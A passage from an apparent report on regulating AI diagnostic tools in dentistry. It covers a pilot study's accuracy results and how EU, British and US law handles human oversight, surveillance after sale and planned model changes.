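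Dentaltown's *JADA Pilot Study Tests Two FDA-Cleared AI Tools* (2026) summarises the closest recent example, a pilot study of two FDA-cleared products. Researchers used full-mouth X-rays and records from 90 patients of the veterans' health system in Los Angeles, with six to 12 months of follow-up. The correct answers came from trained examiners and an adjudication process. The products were best at confirming that disease was absent.

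That strength gives limited reassurance. The researchers emphasised specificity and negative predictive value (the share of unmarked sites that are healthy). In the Cyprus test, Diagnocat's negative predictive value was 96%, even though it missed 27% of the decay.

The MHRA warns that a shared dataset can become outdated or unrepresentative, and that developers may fit their products to it if they also use it during development. A national dataset also cannot replace checks where the software is used. In the invented case, a benchmark without images from the faulty sensor would not have revealed the problem.

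### What the law requires of makers

As of December 2026, the main legal duties are:

| | Human oversight | Surveillance after sale | Planned changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act rules reach medical devices in August 2028 | In force under device law | Significant changes need assessment under device law |
| Great Britain | Depends mainly on the maker's own risk controls | Stronger duties in force since June 2025 | Change plans exist only in draft law |
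| United States | Set for each product through its FDA clearance | Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | The FDA can authorise change plans in advance |

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to collect and analyse data about devices in use. The AI Act will add to these requirements because it classes AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk systems, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and names automation bias as something overseers should be aware of. Article 15 requires makers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A product that stays fixed until its maker releases a retrained version may fall outside that rule, even though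 retraining can produce the same kind of feedback loop.

These requirements don't yet apply to dental software. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them and took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Devices already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives makers a small incentive not to correct faults in older products, because a thorough correction could bring those products under the new rules.

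Great Britain strengthened its surveillance rules in 2025. The MHRA says the rules now put more emphasis on continuous monitoring and evidence from real use, but assume that a device's performance changes in distinct, detectable steps. Makers of products in Class I, the lowest risk class, certify the products themselves, and no approved body (an organisation authorised to assess medical devices) reviews how they carry out surveillance.

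British law on planned changes is still in draft. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker sets out in advance what it may alter, how it will test each change and which results would stop a release. An approved body assesses the plan once, so the maker doesn't need a new assessment for every update. In May 2026, the MHRA (2026) published draft regulations for comment that include such plans for products that approved bodies oversee.

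A government-appointed commission recommended wider use of the plans in September, according to Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the government agreed on 6 October to take forward all 44 of the commission's recommendations. This did not immediately change the law, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026).

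Deciding which changes a plan should allow is hard. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants in a February 2026 workshop thought a plan shouldn't cover any change the maker can't monitor properly. They also wanted makers to track the combined effect of small updates, and considered a change more likely to be significant if it reduced human oversight. One company, DeepX Health, had explored whether it could use a plan to phase out clinicians' confirmation of its skin-cancer software's results. If a product's safety case depends on the dentist's check, phasing out that check would remove one of the case's main claims, even if the model stayed the same.

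NHS England tested a plan for monitoring and changing a program that summarises patients' records. Both tasks relied on the same measures, such as the rate of invented content. Under the plan, a new version could not go ahead if it failed the agreed checks. The maker of a dental imaging program could use false marks and misses in the same way, as long as it measured them on adjudicated samples.

The United States is furthest ahead on planned changes. The FDA developed the idea, as the AI and Digital Regulations Service notes, and Congress added it to device law in December 2022. An American maker with a suitable plan could release the sensor correction without a new submission to the FDA. But if the plan took fewer rejections by dentists as proof of success, the maker could also release a version whose errors dentists had stopped noticing.
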